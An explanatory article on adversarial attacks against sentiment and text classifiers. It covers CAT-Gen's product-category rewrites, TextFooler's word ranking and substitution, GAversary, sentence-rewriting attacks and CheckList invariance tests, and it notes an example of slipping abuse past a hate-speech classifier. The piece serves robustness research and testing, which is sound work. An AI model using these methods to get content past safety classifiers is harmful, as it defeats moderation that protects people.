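# Adversarial product reviews made by changing the product category: methods and effect on sentiment classifiers

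## What it means to fool a sentiment classifier without changing the sentiment

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the attitude in a text, most often as positive or negative. Businesses use these programs on customer reviews, and researchers use reviews to train and compare them. One way to find out what a classifier relies on is to rewrite a review to be about a different kind of product, keep the reviewer's opinion the same, and see whether the label changes.

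*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that rewrites a review for another product category. In one example, a buyer of kitchen goods wrote "amazing knife, used for my edc for a long time" ("edc" is everyday carry, the things a person keeps in their pockets) and "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The model turned this into a review of a phone accessory that opens "amazing case. used for my iphone5 for a long time" and continues "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle".

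Most people would probably call both reviews positive. The phone case review is in odd English and mentions a kindle that doesn't belong there, but the owner still finds the case amazing and has used it for a long time. The classifier labelled the knife review positive and the case review negative. A customer's happiness does not depend on the product's category, so something other than that happiness seems to have changed the label. It is hard to tell what, because the rewriting also replaced "switched" with "problem", and that one word may have affected the label more than the change of product did.

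### The classifiers

A typical classifier takes a review $x$ and computes a probability for each label, say 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative. Its prediction $f(x)$ is the label with the higher probability. With two labels, a rewrite has to lower the probability of the correct label below one half to flip the prediction from right to wrong.

The classifier in the knife example is a word-based convolutional network, a small neural network of the kind that Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described. Each word first becomes a list of 300 numbers, its word vector. A filter, which is a set of weights $w$, then slides along the text and computes at each position

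$$c_i = g(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

where $x_{i:i+h-1}$ stands for the vectors of $h$ neighbouring words, $b$ is a constant and $g$ a simple non-linear function. For each filter the network keeps only the largest $c_i$ anywhere in the text. Kim used 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words, so a review of any length comes down to 300 numbers, and a last layer turns those into label probabilities. Such a network can register that "only problem because" occurs somewhere in a review. It has no way of relating that phrase to the "amazing" eleven words earlier, except by adding up the evidence from both.

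The word vectors come from general text and initially capture little about sentiment. In Kim's vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. The nearest neighbour became "terrible" only after training on labelled reviews.

The other common design of those years, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, reads the words in order and keeps a running summary. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, found convolutional networks generally easier to fool. One attack, which could change only a single word, lowered their convolutional network's accuracy by about 13 points and their LSTMs' by about 4, although a different attack could not push the convolutional network's accuracy below roughly 87%.

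BERT and related models are larger networks that represent each word using the words on both sides of it, near or far. Developers train them on a large amount of general text and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on labelled examples of the task.

Large language models don't need that last step, because they can be asked for the sentiment directly. In February 2026, for *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) gave 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews, one at a time, to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for a one-word answer, positive or negative. The three models were right on 95.4% to 96.8% of the reviews. In French, each model marked 14 to 21 positive reviews as negative but only 2 negative ones as positive. Between 67% and 79% of those misread positive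 reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). Rajiv and colleagues looked for these words only in the reviews that the models got wrong, so their results don't show how common the words are in the rest. Still, the finding makes it more plausible that the stray "problem" in the phone-case review could mislead a classifier.

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers on the same English reviews. Naive Bayes, a decades-old method based on counts of words and short phrases, labelled 88.2% of a sample of Amazon reviews correctly. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 93.5% after fine-tuning, and language models prompted directly reached about 98%. Sada and colleagues warn that these reviews have been public for so long that they may well have been in the language models' training data. On a sentiment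 task with less exposure, Naive Bayes outperformed the language model, 81.7% to 73.0%.

Using only positive and negative labels also makes sentiment classification look easier than it is. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested a fine-tuned BERT model and a prompted language model, Qwen3 32B, on Turkish shop reviews. The models scored 90.4% and 90.8% with two labels, but 83.7% and 77.3% when "neutral" was added. Changing a review's product category can leave it with no clear sentiment. A classifier with two labels must still pick one, and half the time its choice will look like a mistake.

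### The formal definition

Write $y$ for the task label of a review $x$, meaning the correct answer, and $f$ for the victim classifier, the one that the altered text is meant to fool. An adversarial example is a text $x'$ made from $x$ such that

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (x', y) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

An edited review fools a sentiment classifier if its correct label is the same as the original's but the classifier gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues state the error as a change of prediction, $f(x) \neq f(x')$. The two conditions are equivalent if the classifier was right about the original review $x$. If it was wrong, a changed prediction would be a correction.

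The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition, where the standard illustration is a photograph of a panda with a little noise added. People still see a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. The American standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs that resemble the original but alter the model's prediction. With images, if nobody can see the change, the correct label must still be the same.

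Unlike a small change to an image, a change to even one word of a text is noticeable to a reader. Xu and colleagues therefore set four requirements for an adversarial text. It must fool the classifier and resemble the original, as an adversarial image must, but it must also read naturally and keep the original's label. Without the last requirement, the task would be trivial. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" would change the classifier's prediction, but the new prediction would be correct because the sentiment would have changed too.

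Researchers usually report a classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of altered texts it still labels correctly. The more an attack lowers this number, the more successful it is. But robust accuracy is meaningful only if the labels used for scoring are right. If a rewrite turns a positive review into a complaint and the review keeps its positive label, a classifier that correctly predicts negative is marked wrong.

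### Same label, different meaning

In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey that shares an author with CAT-Gen, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) distinguish label preservation from meaning preservation. A change preserves the label if human readers give $x'$ the same task label as $x$, and it preserves meaning if $x'$ has the same meaning as $x$. Meaning preservation is the stronger property because two reviews with the same meaning express the same opinion, but two equally positive reviews can be about entirely different products.

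A good synonym swap preserves both the meaning of a review and its label. The knife review and the phone-case review plainly differ in meaning but share a label, if most readers do call the second one positive. Similarly, the survey classifies an older trick against question-answering systems, adding a distracting sentence to the passage, as an edit that changes the meaning but not the correct answer.

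Some researchers would not accept such edits as adversarial examples. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), which deals with systems that turn one text into another, requires the altered input to preserve meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes showing judges both texts, asking them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, and accepting an average of 4 or more. A category change should fail this test every time, because it is designed to change the meaning. Wang and colleagues describe the output of CAT-Gen as "semantically close to input sentences", but "label-preserving" is more accurate, because the output keeps the opinion and much of the sentence frame while changing the subject.

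Claiming that a rewrite preserves only the sentiment is weaker than claiming that it preserves the meaning, but it needs more defending. An attacker who preserves a review's meaning can keep its sentiment label. An attacker who changes the product has to assume that the category is irrelevant to the sentiment and that the rewriting changed nothing else. The first assumption is reasonable for most reviews but not all, because some words are positive for one product and negative for another, as "unpredictable" is for a thriller and for brakes. The second depends on how good the rewriting model is. Wang and colleagues simply keep the original label. Xu and colleagues hold that only human readers can check whether the sentiment survived, since a formula for deciding this would itself be a sentiment classifier or something very like one.

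### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the target classifier. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. The attacker can use the model's internal weights to calculate the gradient, which measures how the prediction would respond to a tiny change in each input number. This works very well on images. With text, a slightly shifted word vector usually matches no word, so the attacker has to round it to the nearest real one. Xu and colleagues tested three methods that did this and found that they tended to produce incoherent text.

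A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the system's output. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can see whether a change is helping before the label flips (NIST calls this a score-based attack). If it returns only labels, the attack is decision-based, and the attacker has less information. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the system, such as its design but not its weights.

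An attacker without convenient access to the target classifier can build a substitute, find texts that fool it, and try them on the target. If the texts fool the target too, they are said to transfer. The term also covers examples that still fool a retrained copy of the classifier they were made for. An example that fools only one network may exploit an accident of its training, but if it fools several, it more likely exploits something they all learned from the data.

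Changing the category requires little access to the classifier under attack. According to NIST, recent black-box methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries per example. Wang and colleagues used ten categories, so each review has nine possible rewrites, and their model picks the one on which the classifier does worst. To do this, it needs only the classifier's output probabilities. "Attack" mostly means a test here, since it is hard to see how a seller would gain from replacing a knife review with a phone-case review that fools the classifier.

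### Perplexity and BLEU-4

Two automatic measures turn up constantly in this work. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and researchers use it as a stand-in for fluency. For a text of $T$ words it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. "I used this case for a long time" should score low and "I used this time for a long case" much higher. Only scores from the same language model are comparable: three models gave CAT-Gen's rewrites perplexities of 729.5, 868.7 and 358.9.

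BLEU-4 measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference, here the original review. It is the geometric mean of the fractions of the new text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the original, with a penalty if the new text is shorter. Ignoring punctuation, the phone-case review shares 17 of its 21 single words with the original but only 7 of its 18 four-word sequences, and its BLEU-4 is about 57 out of 100.

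Xu and colleagues want a high BLEU-4 score, as a sign that the altered text has stayed close to the original, while Wang and colleagues want a low one, as a sign of variety, so whether 57 is good depends on the aim. In either case, the score doesn't show much about whether the sentiment has changed. A review in which "awful" replaces "amazing" will have a high BLEU-4 score and may be perfectly fluent. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, one attack had high BLEU scores even though human judges thought its rewrites were poor paraphrases.

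### The Amazon reviews

Most of this would be hard to study without Amazon, where every review has a star rating and every product has a category. Researchers can use these as sentiment and product labels without paying anyone to annotate the reviews. McAuley's *Amazon product data* describes the collection behind CAT-Gen, which has 142.8 million reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, with files for 24 categories. The categories vary widely in size, from 22.5 million reviews of books to about 500,000 of musical instruments. The McAuley Lab has since released a version that runs to September 2023, with 571.54 million reviews in 33 categories.

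*Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) converts star ratings into sentiment labels by counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. It drops three-star reviews because some of them are not obviously either. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) describes a dataset labeled this way, with 1.8 million training reviews and 200,000 test reviews per label. This dataset is Amazon Polarity, from which Sada and colleagues drew their sample. Wang and colleagues selected their own reviews, excluding any longer than 25 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and trained the sentiment classifier on 80,000 positive and 80,000 negative reviews.

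Star ratings do not always match the sentiment of the text. A customer can give four stars and write mostly about the one thing that broke. The McAuley Lab's sample review has three stars and the title "Meh", yet its author found the product much too small and will not buy it again. The problem is worse for a rewritten review, because no customer rated it. When a knife review is rewritten to describe a phone case, it keeps the rating the customer gave the knife.

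## How changing the product differs from changing single words

Most attacks on text classifiers replace a few words with near-synonyms. A good synonym preserves the meaning and therefore the label, but changing the product alters the meaning, so the original label may no longer be correct. The advantages of changing the product are easiest to see in comparison with a word-level attack such as TextFooler. Jin, Jin and colleagues described TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), and many later researchers compare their own attacks with it.

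### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is a black-box attack that works from the classifier's output probabilities. It first finds out which words the classifier relies on. It deletes each word $w_i$ from the review $x$ in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label $y$ falls:

$$I_{w_i} = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here $F_y$ is the classifier's score for the label $y$, and $x_{\setminus w_i}$ is the review without the word $w_i$. If deleting the word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the increase in the new label's score to the word's importance score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would spoil the grammar.

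TextFooler starts with the most influential word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements, choosing the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the original word's, with a minimum of 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Because ordinary word vectors can put "good" close to "bad", Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. For the knife review, the candidates for "knife" might include "blade" but probably not "case".

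TextFooler then applies two filters. The first drops any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a single vector, to compare the text before and after the replacement. If the two vectors are not similar enough, TextFooler drops the candidate. In a remark about computer-animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used this second filter and with "diction" when it didn't. Jin and colleagues write that the filter compares the new text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the text from one replacement earlier, which could let small shifts add up.

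If any remaining candidate word flips the label, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. In one movie review, replacing "impossibly contrived situations" with "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the classifier's label.

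Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut the accuracy of almost all the classifiers they attacked to below 10% while changing fewer than 20% of the words. In their detailed results, accuracy fell below 10% in every test on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but in only 9 of the 15 combinations of classifier and dataset for text classification. BERT kept an accuracy of 11.5% to 19.3% on four of the five text classification datasets. Accuracy still fell sharply, in one case from 89.2% to 0.0% for a convolutional network on long film reviews after changes to only 3.5% of the words.

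Most of TextFooler's effect comes from its ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of short movie reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. BERT's classifications evidently depended on a few words, and TextFooler needed an average of only 166 queries per review to find and replace them.

Most of these texts fooled only the classifier that TextFooler had built them for. On the long film reviews, BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the texts that had fooled the LSTM, not much below its 90.9% on ordinary reviews. The lowest accuracy was 74.9%, by the convolutional network on the same texts. Jin and colleagues call this moderate transfer, which seems to overstate it.

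The attack's success also depends heavily on how strict the filters are. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tightened them, and TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues that success rate alone is a poor measure, because a looser similarity constraint lets in more bad texts and makes the attack look stronger.

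### Word-level attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a word-level attack that replaces TextFooler's one-word-at-a-time search with a genetic algorithm. GAversary keeps a population of altered versions of a text, each stored as a list of replacements. In every round it favours the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier, combines pairs of them by taking each replacement with a 50% chance, and then adds a new replacement at a random position. To choose the new word, it finds the words whose vectors best fit the context of up to four words on either side, and takes the one that moves the prediction furthest. It has no part-of-speech filter or similarity threshold.

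Both attacks have results on AG News, a collection of short news items that a classifier sorts into four topics:

| Classifier | TextFooler: accuracy before and after | Words changed | GAversary: accuracy before and after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 91.5% → 1.5% | 15.2% | 91.6% → 56.9% | 13.1% |
| LSTM | 91.3% → 3.8% | 18.6% | 91.6% → 62.1% | 12.7% |
| BERT | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 95.1% → 73.2% | 12.3% |

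On these figures the 2026 attack is much weaker, but Singh and colleagues did not run TextFooler. In their test, GAversary did better than two other word-level attacks, BAE and A2T, which left BERT at 81.6% and 82.9%. GAversary was far more damaging on short movie reviews, where it brought BERT down from 84.2% to 19.5%.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the methods. In attacks on BERT using movie reviews, GAversary changed a larger share of the words than TextFooler (20.7% against 16.7%), yet Singh and colleagues report a higher average similarity to the original (0.84 against 0.65). Both groups used the Universal Sentence Encoder, but I would guess they applied it differently.

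Single-word replacements vary in quality. GAversary turned "Congress" into "Senate" and "final frontier" into "ultimate frontier", which few readers would notice, but it also produced "a emphatic , naturally whopping piece of low-budget filmmaking". Singh and colleagues found that all three attacks tended to replace names with similar names, such as Melbourne with another Australian city. City names have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, but changing the city in a news item changes what it reports.

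*Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a word-level attack, although it describes the method as working across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. The attack uses the gradient to find the most influential words, then replaces them with synonyms from a thesaurus until the label flips, so it needs more access to the model than TextFooler does. It lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 6.7% by changing 8.6% of the words. Another recent attack of broadly the same kind left BERT at 73.2% on the same collection, and neither result can be interpreted well without knowing the rules the attack followed.

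### Rewriting the whole sentence

An attacker can also reword a whole sentence while trying to keep its content. In an example from *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020), the program RewritingSampler changed the headline "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" to "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier's label changed from world news to business. TextFooler could not have found this rewrite, because it would have had to replace "Turkey" with "EU" as if they were synonyms.

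RewritingSampler blanks out a random word and asks BERT how probable each word in its vocabulary is in the gap. It then multiplies each probability by a factor that penalises drift in meaning:

$$p(z) \propto p_{\text{BERT}}(z) \cdot \exp\big(-\kappa \max(0,\ \sigma - s(z))\big)$$

Here $s(z)$ is the similarity between the original and the sentence with the word $z$ in the gap, $\sigma$ is the target similarity, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program draws a word at random from these weighted options, fills the gap, and repeats the process at another position. On AG News it did this 50 times per round, for up to two rounds. The program may move a name within the sentence but may not delete its last mention.

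Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni measure the similarity of two sentences by adding up the vectors of each sentence's content words and taking the cosine between the two sums. The sums do not depend on word order, so a rewrite can restructure a sentence freely, but swapping "Turkey" and "EU" would not change the score either. Under their stricter rule, a rewrite counts only if its similarity is at least 0.95 and its perplexity is no more than double the original's. BERT's accuracy on AG News was then 76.8% under RewritingSampler and 84.0% under TextFooler. With looser limits, the best version of RewritingSampler lowered it to 49.3% and TextFooler to 66.7%.

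Rewrites do not always preserve the content. In one, the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive became a "software maker", and the classifier changed the story's label from business to technology. The rewrite changed the product by accident, and since the classifier's task was to identify the topic, its new answer is at least defensible. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives a clearer example of the same problem. Changing "she" to "he" may well flip the output of a gender classifier, but the attack is invalid because the right answer has changed too. Whether a change of subject is legitimate depends on the classifier's task.

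Rewriting a review can also change its actual sentiment. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni tune a separate BERT model for each label and leave that label's texts out of the tuning data, so that rewrites are more likely to fool the classifier. When there are only two labels, a model tuned on positive reviews rewrites the negative ones. One critic wrote that a film's ideas "just won't fly with most intelligent viewers", and the rewrite begins "this rather intelligent movie". The classifier switched from negative to positive, but many human readers would also judge the rewrite to be positive.

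The same group at MIT later developed a more careful method, Rewrite and Rollback (*R&R*; Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021). It blanks out three neighbouring words at a time and fills the gap with two, three or four new ones. A score combines fluency, similarity to the original and progress towards fooling the classifier. The program accepts any rewrite that raises this score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape dead ends. Every ten steps, it goes through the texts that already fool the classifier and undoes any unnecessary edits.

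The changes left after rollback can be very small. In "don't be fooled by the impressive cast list", the program changed "the" to "this", and the classifier then labelled the review positive, although it still calls the film "pure junk". With a minimum similarity of 0.95, measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, Rewrite and Rollback fooled BERT on 54.1% of the news items that BERT had labelled correctly, compared with 16.8% for TextFooler. The method assumes that a text this similar keeps its label, but the human judges recruited by Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues did not always agree that it did.

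### The three kinds of change compared

Zang and colleagues divide a word-level attack into two problems, narrowing down the possible texts and searching among those that are left. The same division works for the other attacks:

| | Word-level attack | Sentence rewriting | Category change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to stay fixed | Meaning and most of the wording | Meaning | Sentiment |
| Searched over | Near-synonyms of influential words | Words and phrases that a language model proposes | Other product categories |
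| Words changed | 3.5% to 22% in TextFooler's classification tests | Many more than TextFooler with RewritingSampler; fewer where a program undoes needless edits | Whatever the new product requires; 4 of 21 in the phone-case review |
| Guard on validity | Part-of-speech and similarity filters | Limits on similarity and perplexity | The assumption that category has no bearing on sentiment |

These attacks differ more in which words they change than in how many. Changing four words out of 21, or 19%, is well within TextFooler's range, although CAT-Gen's rewrites generally share less wording with the original than TextFooler's do. Wang and colleagues argue that swapping synonyms or neighbouring words could hardly produce their texts, and the knife review supports this, since no chain of good synonyms connects "knife" to "phone case".

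The searches also differ in size. If ten words in a review have 50 possible replacements each, the review has $51^{10}$ versions, or about $10^{17}$. TextFooler and GAversary can examine only a tiny fraction of these, and they use the classifier's responses to choose which ones to try. An attacker who changes the category can try all nine rewrites. If a rewrite has kept the review's sentiment, a classifier that fails on it has failed a much less targeted test than one that fails after hundreds of queries aimed at its weak points.

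### Why a similarity threshold rejects a good category change

The same similarity thresholds would not work well for category changes, as a small calculation shows. A flawless rewrite of the knife review might read, "amazing case, used for my iphone for a long time, only switched because i got tired of the same old case". RewritingSampler's measure is the cosine between the sums of the content-word vectors in the original and the rewrite. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation assumes that every word vector has length 1 and that any two different words have a cosine of 0.

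Each text then has nine content words that occur once and one ("knife" or "case") that occurs twice, so each sum has a squared length of $9 + 2^2 = 13$. Eight of the words are common to both texts, which gives

$$\cos = \frac{8}{13} \approx 0.62.$$

Replacing "amazing" with "awful" in the original knife review changes only one word, so the similarity is $12/13 \approx 0.92$. A threshold of 0.90 would accept this rewrite even though it reverses the opinion's most important word, and would reject the product change, which keeps the opinion.

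Real word vectors are not at right angles to each other, so both scores would be higher, possibly by a lot. The reversal's score would probably rise too, since words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. A good sentence encoder might be better at detecting "awful", but it would not help with the phone case, because an encoder that captures meaning more accurately should more reliably separate a review of a knife from a review of a phone case.

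### Words from another domain

Zhang, Huang and colleagues treat a word from the wrong domain as a defect in *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (IJCAI 2023). In their example, BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacement words, changed "performances" to "finances" in a movie review that said "the performances are immaculate". The sentence is still grammatical, but it now seems to come from a financial report. They also object to reversals of meaning, as when a similar attack changed "the top japanese animations" to "the bottom japanese animations".

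Their remedy is to train the language model that proposes the words. They tune it on texts from a related source, such as other film reviews, and train it to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. For "performances" it then suggested "script", which fits the topic of film but produces the ungrammatical "the script are immaculate". On short movie reviews, the finished attack fooled BERT 65.4% of the time and changed 11.8% of the words. TextFooler, with the same limit on queries, fooled it 63.4% of the time and changed 20.8% of the words.

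In one of the smaller experiments, tuning on film reviews alone, without the training on synonyms, left the success rate almost unchanged, at 56.7% compared with 56.4% for an untuned BERT. Out-of-place words like "finances" therefore do not seem to have been what fooled the classifier, at least in that test.

"Finances" is a problem because the rest of the review is still about a film. The same objection doesn't necessarily apply to CAT-Gen, which deliberately brings in words from another domain, because a rewrite that changes everything that identifies the product can be an ordinary review of something else. The stray "kindle" in the phone-case review is a defect whether the standard is to avoid words from other domains or to keep the whole review about one product.

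### Who would attack a classifier this way

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, what they know and what they are allowed to change. It is easy to think of a plausible threat model for attacks that preserve meaning. Rewrite and Rollback changed "go back under your rock" to "go back under the rock" in an abusive message, and a hate-speech classifier then labelled the message harmless. The recipient would still read it as abuse, so the sender benefits from the wrong label.

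Changing the product category gives an attacker no such gain. If a manufacturer wants a classifier to label a complaint about its kettle as praise, turning it into a complaint about a novel doesn't help, because the review is no longer about the kettle. The same is true of an attacker who cares only about overall sentiment counts. Singh and colleagues mention investors who use automated sentiment analysis to decide what to buy and sell. Misleading them would take texts about the right company, so the attacker would have to keep the subject the same. An attacker who is free to post anything doesn't need to start from someone else's review.

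A category change is therefore more useful to people who build or buy a classifier. The result matters to them even if nobody is attacking them, because shops keep adding new kinds of products and customers will review those too.

### Category changes as invariance tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduces CheckList, a method for testing language systems that includes the invariance test. In this test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the label and counts how often the prediction changes. The test comes from metamorphic testing of software, in which a tester checks the relation between two outputs without needing to know the correct answer for either. An invariance test therefore works on reviews that have no star ratings.

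Ribeiro and colleagues applied such tests to tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, changed the predicted sentiment in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft's commercial sentiment service, 14.8% for Amazon's and 20.8% for Google's, as of November 2019. The failure rates for fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, were 7.6% and 6.4%. Swapping people's names caused fewer failures, with rates between 2.4% and 15.1%.

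One CheckList template makes a small category change by producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food", with "flight" or "service" as alternatives to "food". A tester can read the short list of alternatives and be confident that nothing else in the sentence has changed. CAT-Gen covers far more of the ways real reviews differ between products, but a failure is harder to interpret, as with the stray "problem" in the phone-case review.

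A classifier that labels every review positive would pass every invariance test, so CheckList also has directional tests, in which the tester makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive, yet additions of this kind raised Google's score in 34.6% of cases. A tester could check a category change in a similar way by reversing the opinion in the phone-case review and seeing whether the label changes. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies this kind of software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

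An attack and an invariance test also count failures differently. CheckList reports how often a change alters the prediction, while CAT-Gen picks the worst of nine rewrites for each review. Suppose that any single change of category flips the label 7% of the time, and that the nine rewrites of a review succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of them flips the label is

$$1 - 0.93^9 \approx 0.48.$$

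If robust accuracy counts only the worst of nine rewrites of each review, and errors on those rewrites are independent, a classifier that handles 93% of category changes correctly would appear to fail on almost half of all reviews. The errors are unlikely to be independent, so the real inflation would be smaller, but robust accuracy calculated this way would still not measure how often an ordinary change of product causes a mistake.

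## CAT-Gen, a model that rewrites a review for another product category

Wang and colleagues built CAT-Gen because they saw faults in two kinds of earlier attack. Word-level attacks can produce clumsy or inaccurate sentences, as when TextFooler turned "The two men are friends" into "The three men are dudes". Other attacks convert a sentence into a list of numbers, change the numbers slightly and convert them back into words. Their output is more varied but may bear little relation to the original. One turned "two friends waiting for a family together" into "the two workers are married".

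CAT-Gen also converts a review into numbers and back, but it takes the product category as a separate input and deliberately changes only that input. An encoder summarises the review as a list of numbers, $z$. A small network called the projector turns the category into another list, $c$, of 256 numbers. A decoder then writes a review from $z$ and $c$, one word at a time. The encoder and decoder are recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. The system also has two convolutional classifiers. One predicts a review's category and guides the decoder's training, and the other predicts its sentiment and is the model being attacked.

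Nobody has thousands of paired reviews that express the same opinion about products in two categories, such as a knife and a phone case, which would make training simple. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017) addresses the same shortage for changes of style. Wang and colleagues train the decoder on two tasks that don't need pairs. It learns to copy a review and to write text that the category classifier assigns to the intended category. The design is close to the one in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017), which Hu, Yang and colleagues used to control the sentiment and tense of short sentences.

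### Learning to copy a review

In the first stage of training, the model receives a review $s_a$ and its true category $a$, and it has to reproduce the review. The loss is

$$\ell_{c,z} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_a^t \mid s_a^{<t};\, c, z)$$

where $s_a^t$ is the review's $t$-th word and $s_a^{<t}$ stands for the words before it. At each position the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss grows as the probability of the correct word shrinks. A decoder that gave each correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 per word, and a perfect copier would have a loss of zero. During this stage the decoder always sees the real preceding words, even if it would have chosen others. This method, called teacher forcing, stops one early mistake from spoiling the rest of the sentence.

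Copying hardly requires the decoder to use the category $c$. The encoder has read the word "knife", so its summary $z$ can contain everything needed to write "knife" again, whatever $c$ is. Wang and colleagues found that the output sometimes tended to repeat the input. Keeping the projector small and applying dropout of 0.5 to $z$ helped to stabilise training. This dropout sets a random half of the numbers in $z$ to zero at each training step. The dropout probably helped because a decoder with only part of $z$ has to get some of its information from $c$.

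*Control, Generate, Augment* (2020) addresses this leak more directly. It uses a discriminator, a network trained to predict a sentence's attributes from its summary, and aims to give two sentences the same summary if they differ only in those attributes. CAT-Gen has no such requirement, so traces of the old product can stay in $z$.

### Writing the review for another category

The second stage changes the category. The projector converts the new category $a'$ into a code $c'$, and the decoder writes a review $s_{a'}$ from $c'$ and the old summary $z$. No correct rewrite exists for comparison, so the category classifier scores the result. Wang and colleagues train this classifier beforehand and then freeze it, updating only the decoder. If the classifier were also updated, training might lower the loss by making it label almost any text with the new category.

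The loss for this stage is

$$\ell_{c',z} = -\mathbb{E}_{p(c')p(z)}\left[\log q_A(c' \mid D_\tau(c', z))\right]$$

Here $D_\tau(c', z)$ is the decoder's output, $q_A$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the requested category, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over summaries and categories. If the requested category is "phone", the loss is 2.30 when the classifier assigns it a probability of 0.1 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

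To reduce this loss, training must calculate how a small change in the decoder's weights would affect the classifier's output. This doesn't work if the decoder simply picks the most probable word at each position. Suppose that at one position it gives "knife" a probability of 0.5, "case" 0.3 and "pan" 0.2. A small change in the weights might move "knife" to 0.49 and "case" to 0.31, but the decoder would still pick "knife". The classifier would receive the same text, so the gradient would be zero even though "case" would have reduced the loss.

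Wang and colleagues solve this with soft embeddings. The classifier doesn't receive the vector for "knife" but a weighted mixture of the vectors for all the candidate words. When "case" gains a little weight, the mixture shifts a little and so does the classifier's output. The weights come from a formula that Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016):

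$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the decoder's probability for word $i$ and $g_i$ is a random number. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: the word with the highest total $\log \pi_i + g_i$ is word $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$. The formula therefore imitates a random draw from the decoder's probabilities, while leaving the result smooth enough for gradients.

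The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the mixture is to a single word. Leaving out the random numbers, the example above gives these weights:

| Temperature | knife | case | pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

At a low temperature, the classifier's input is very close to the finished text, but the gradients vary a lot between random draws. Raising the temperature makes the gradients steadier, but the input becomes a blend of words that doesn't match any real text. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but keep it above zero.

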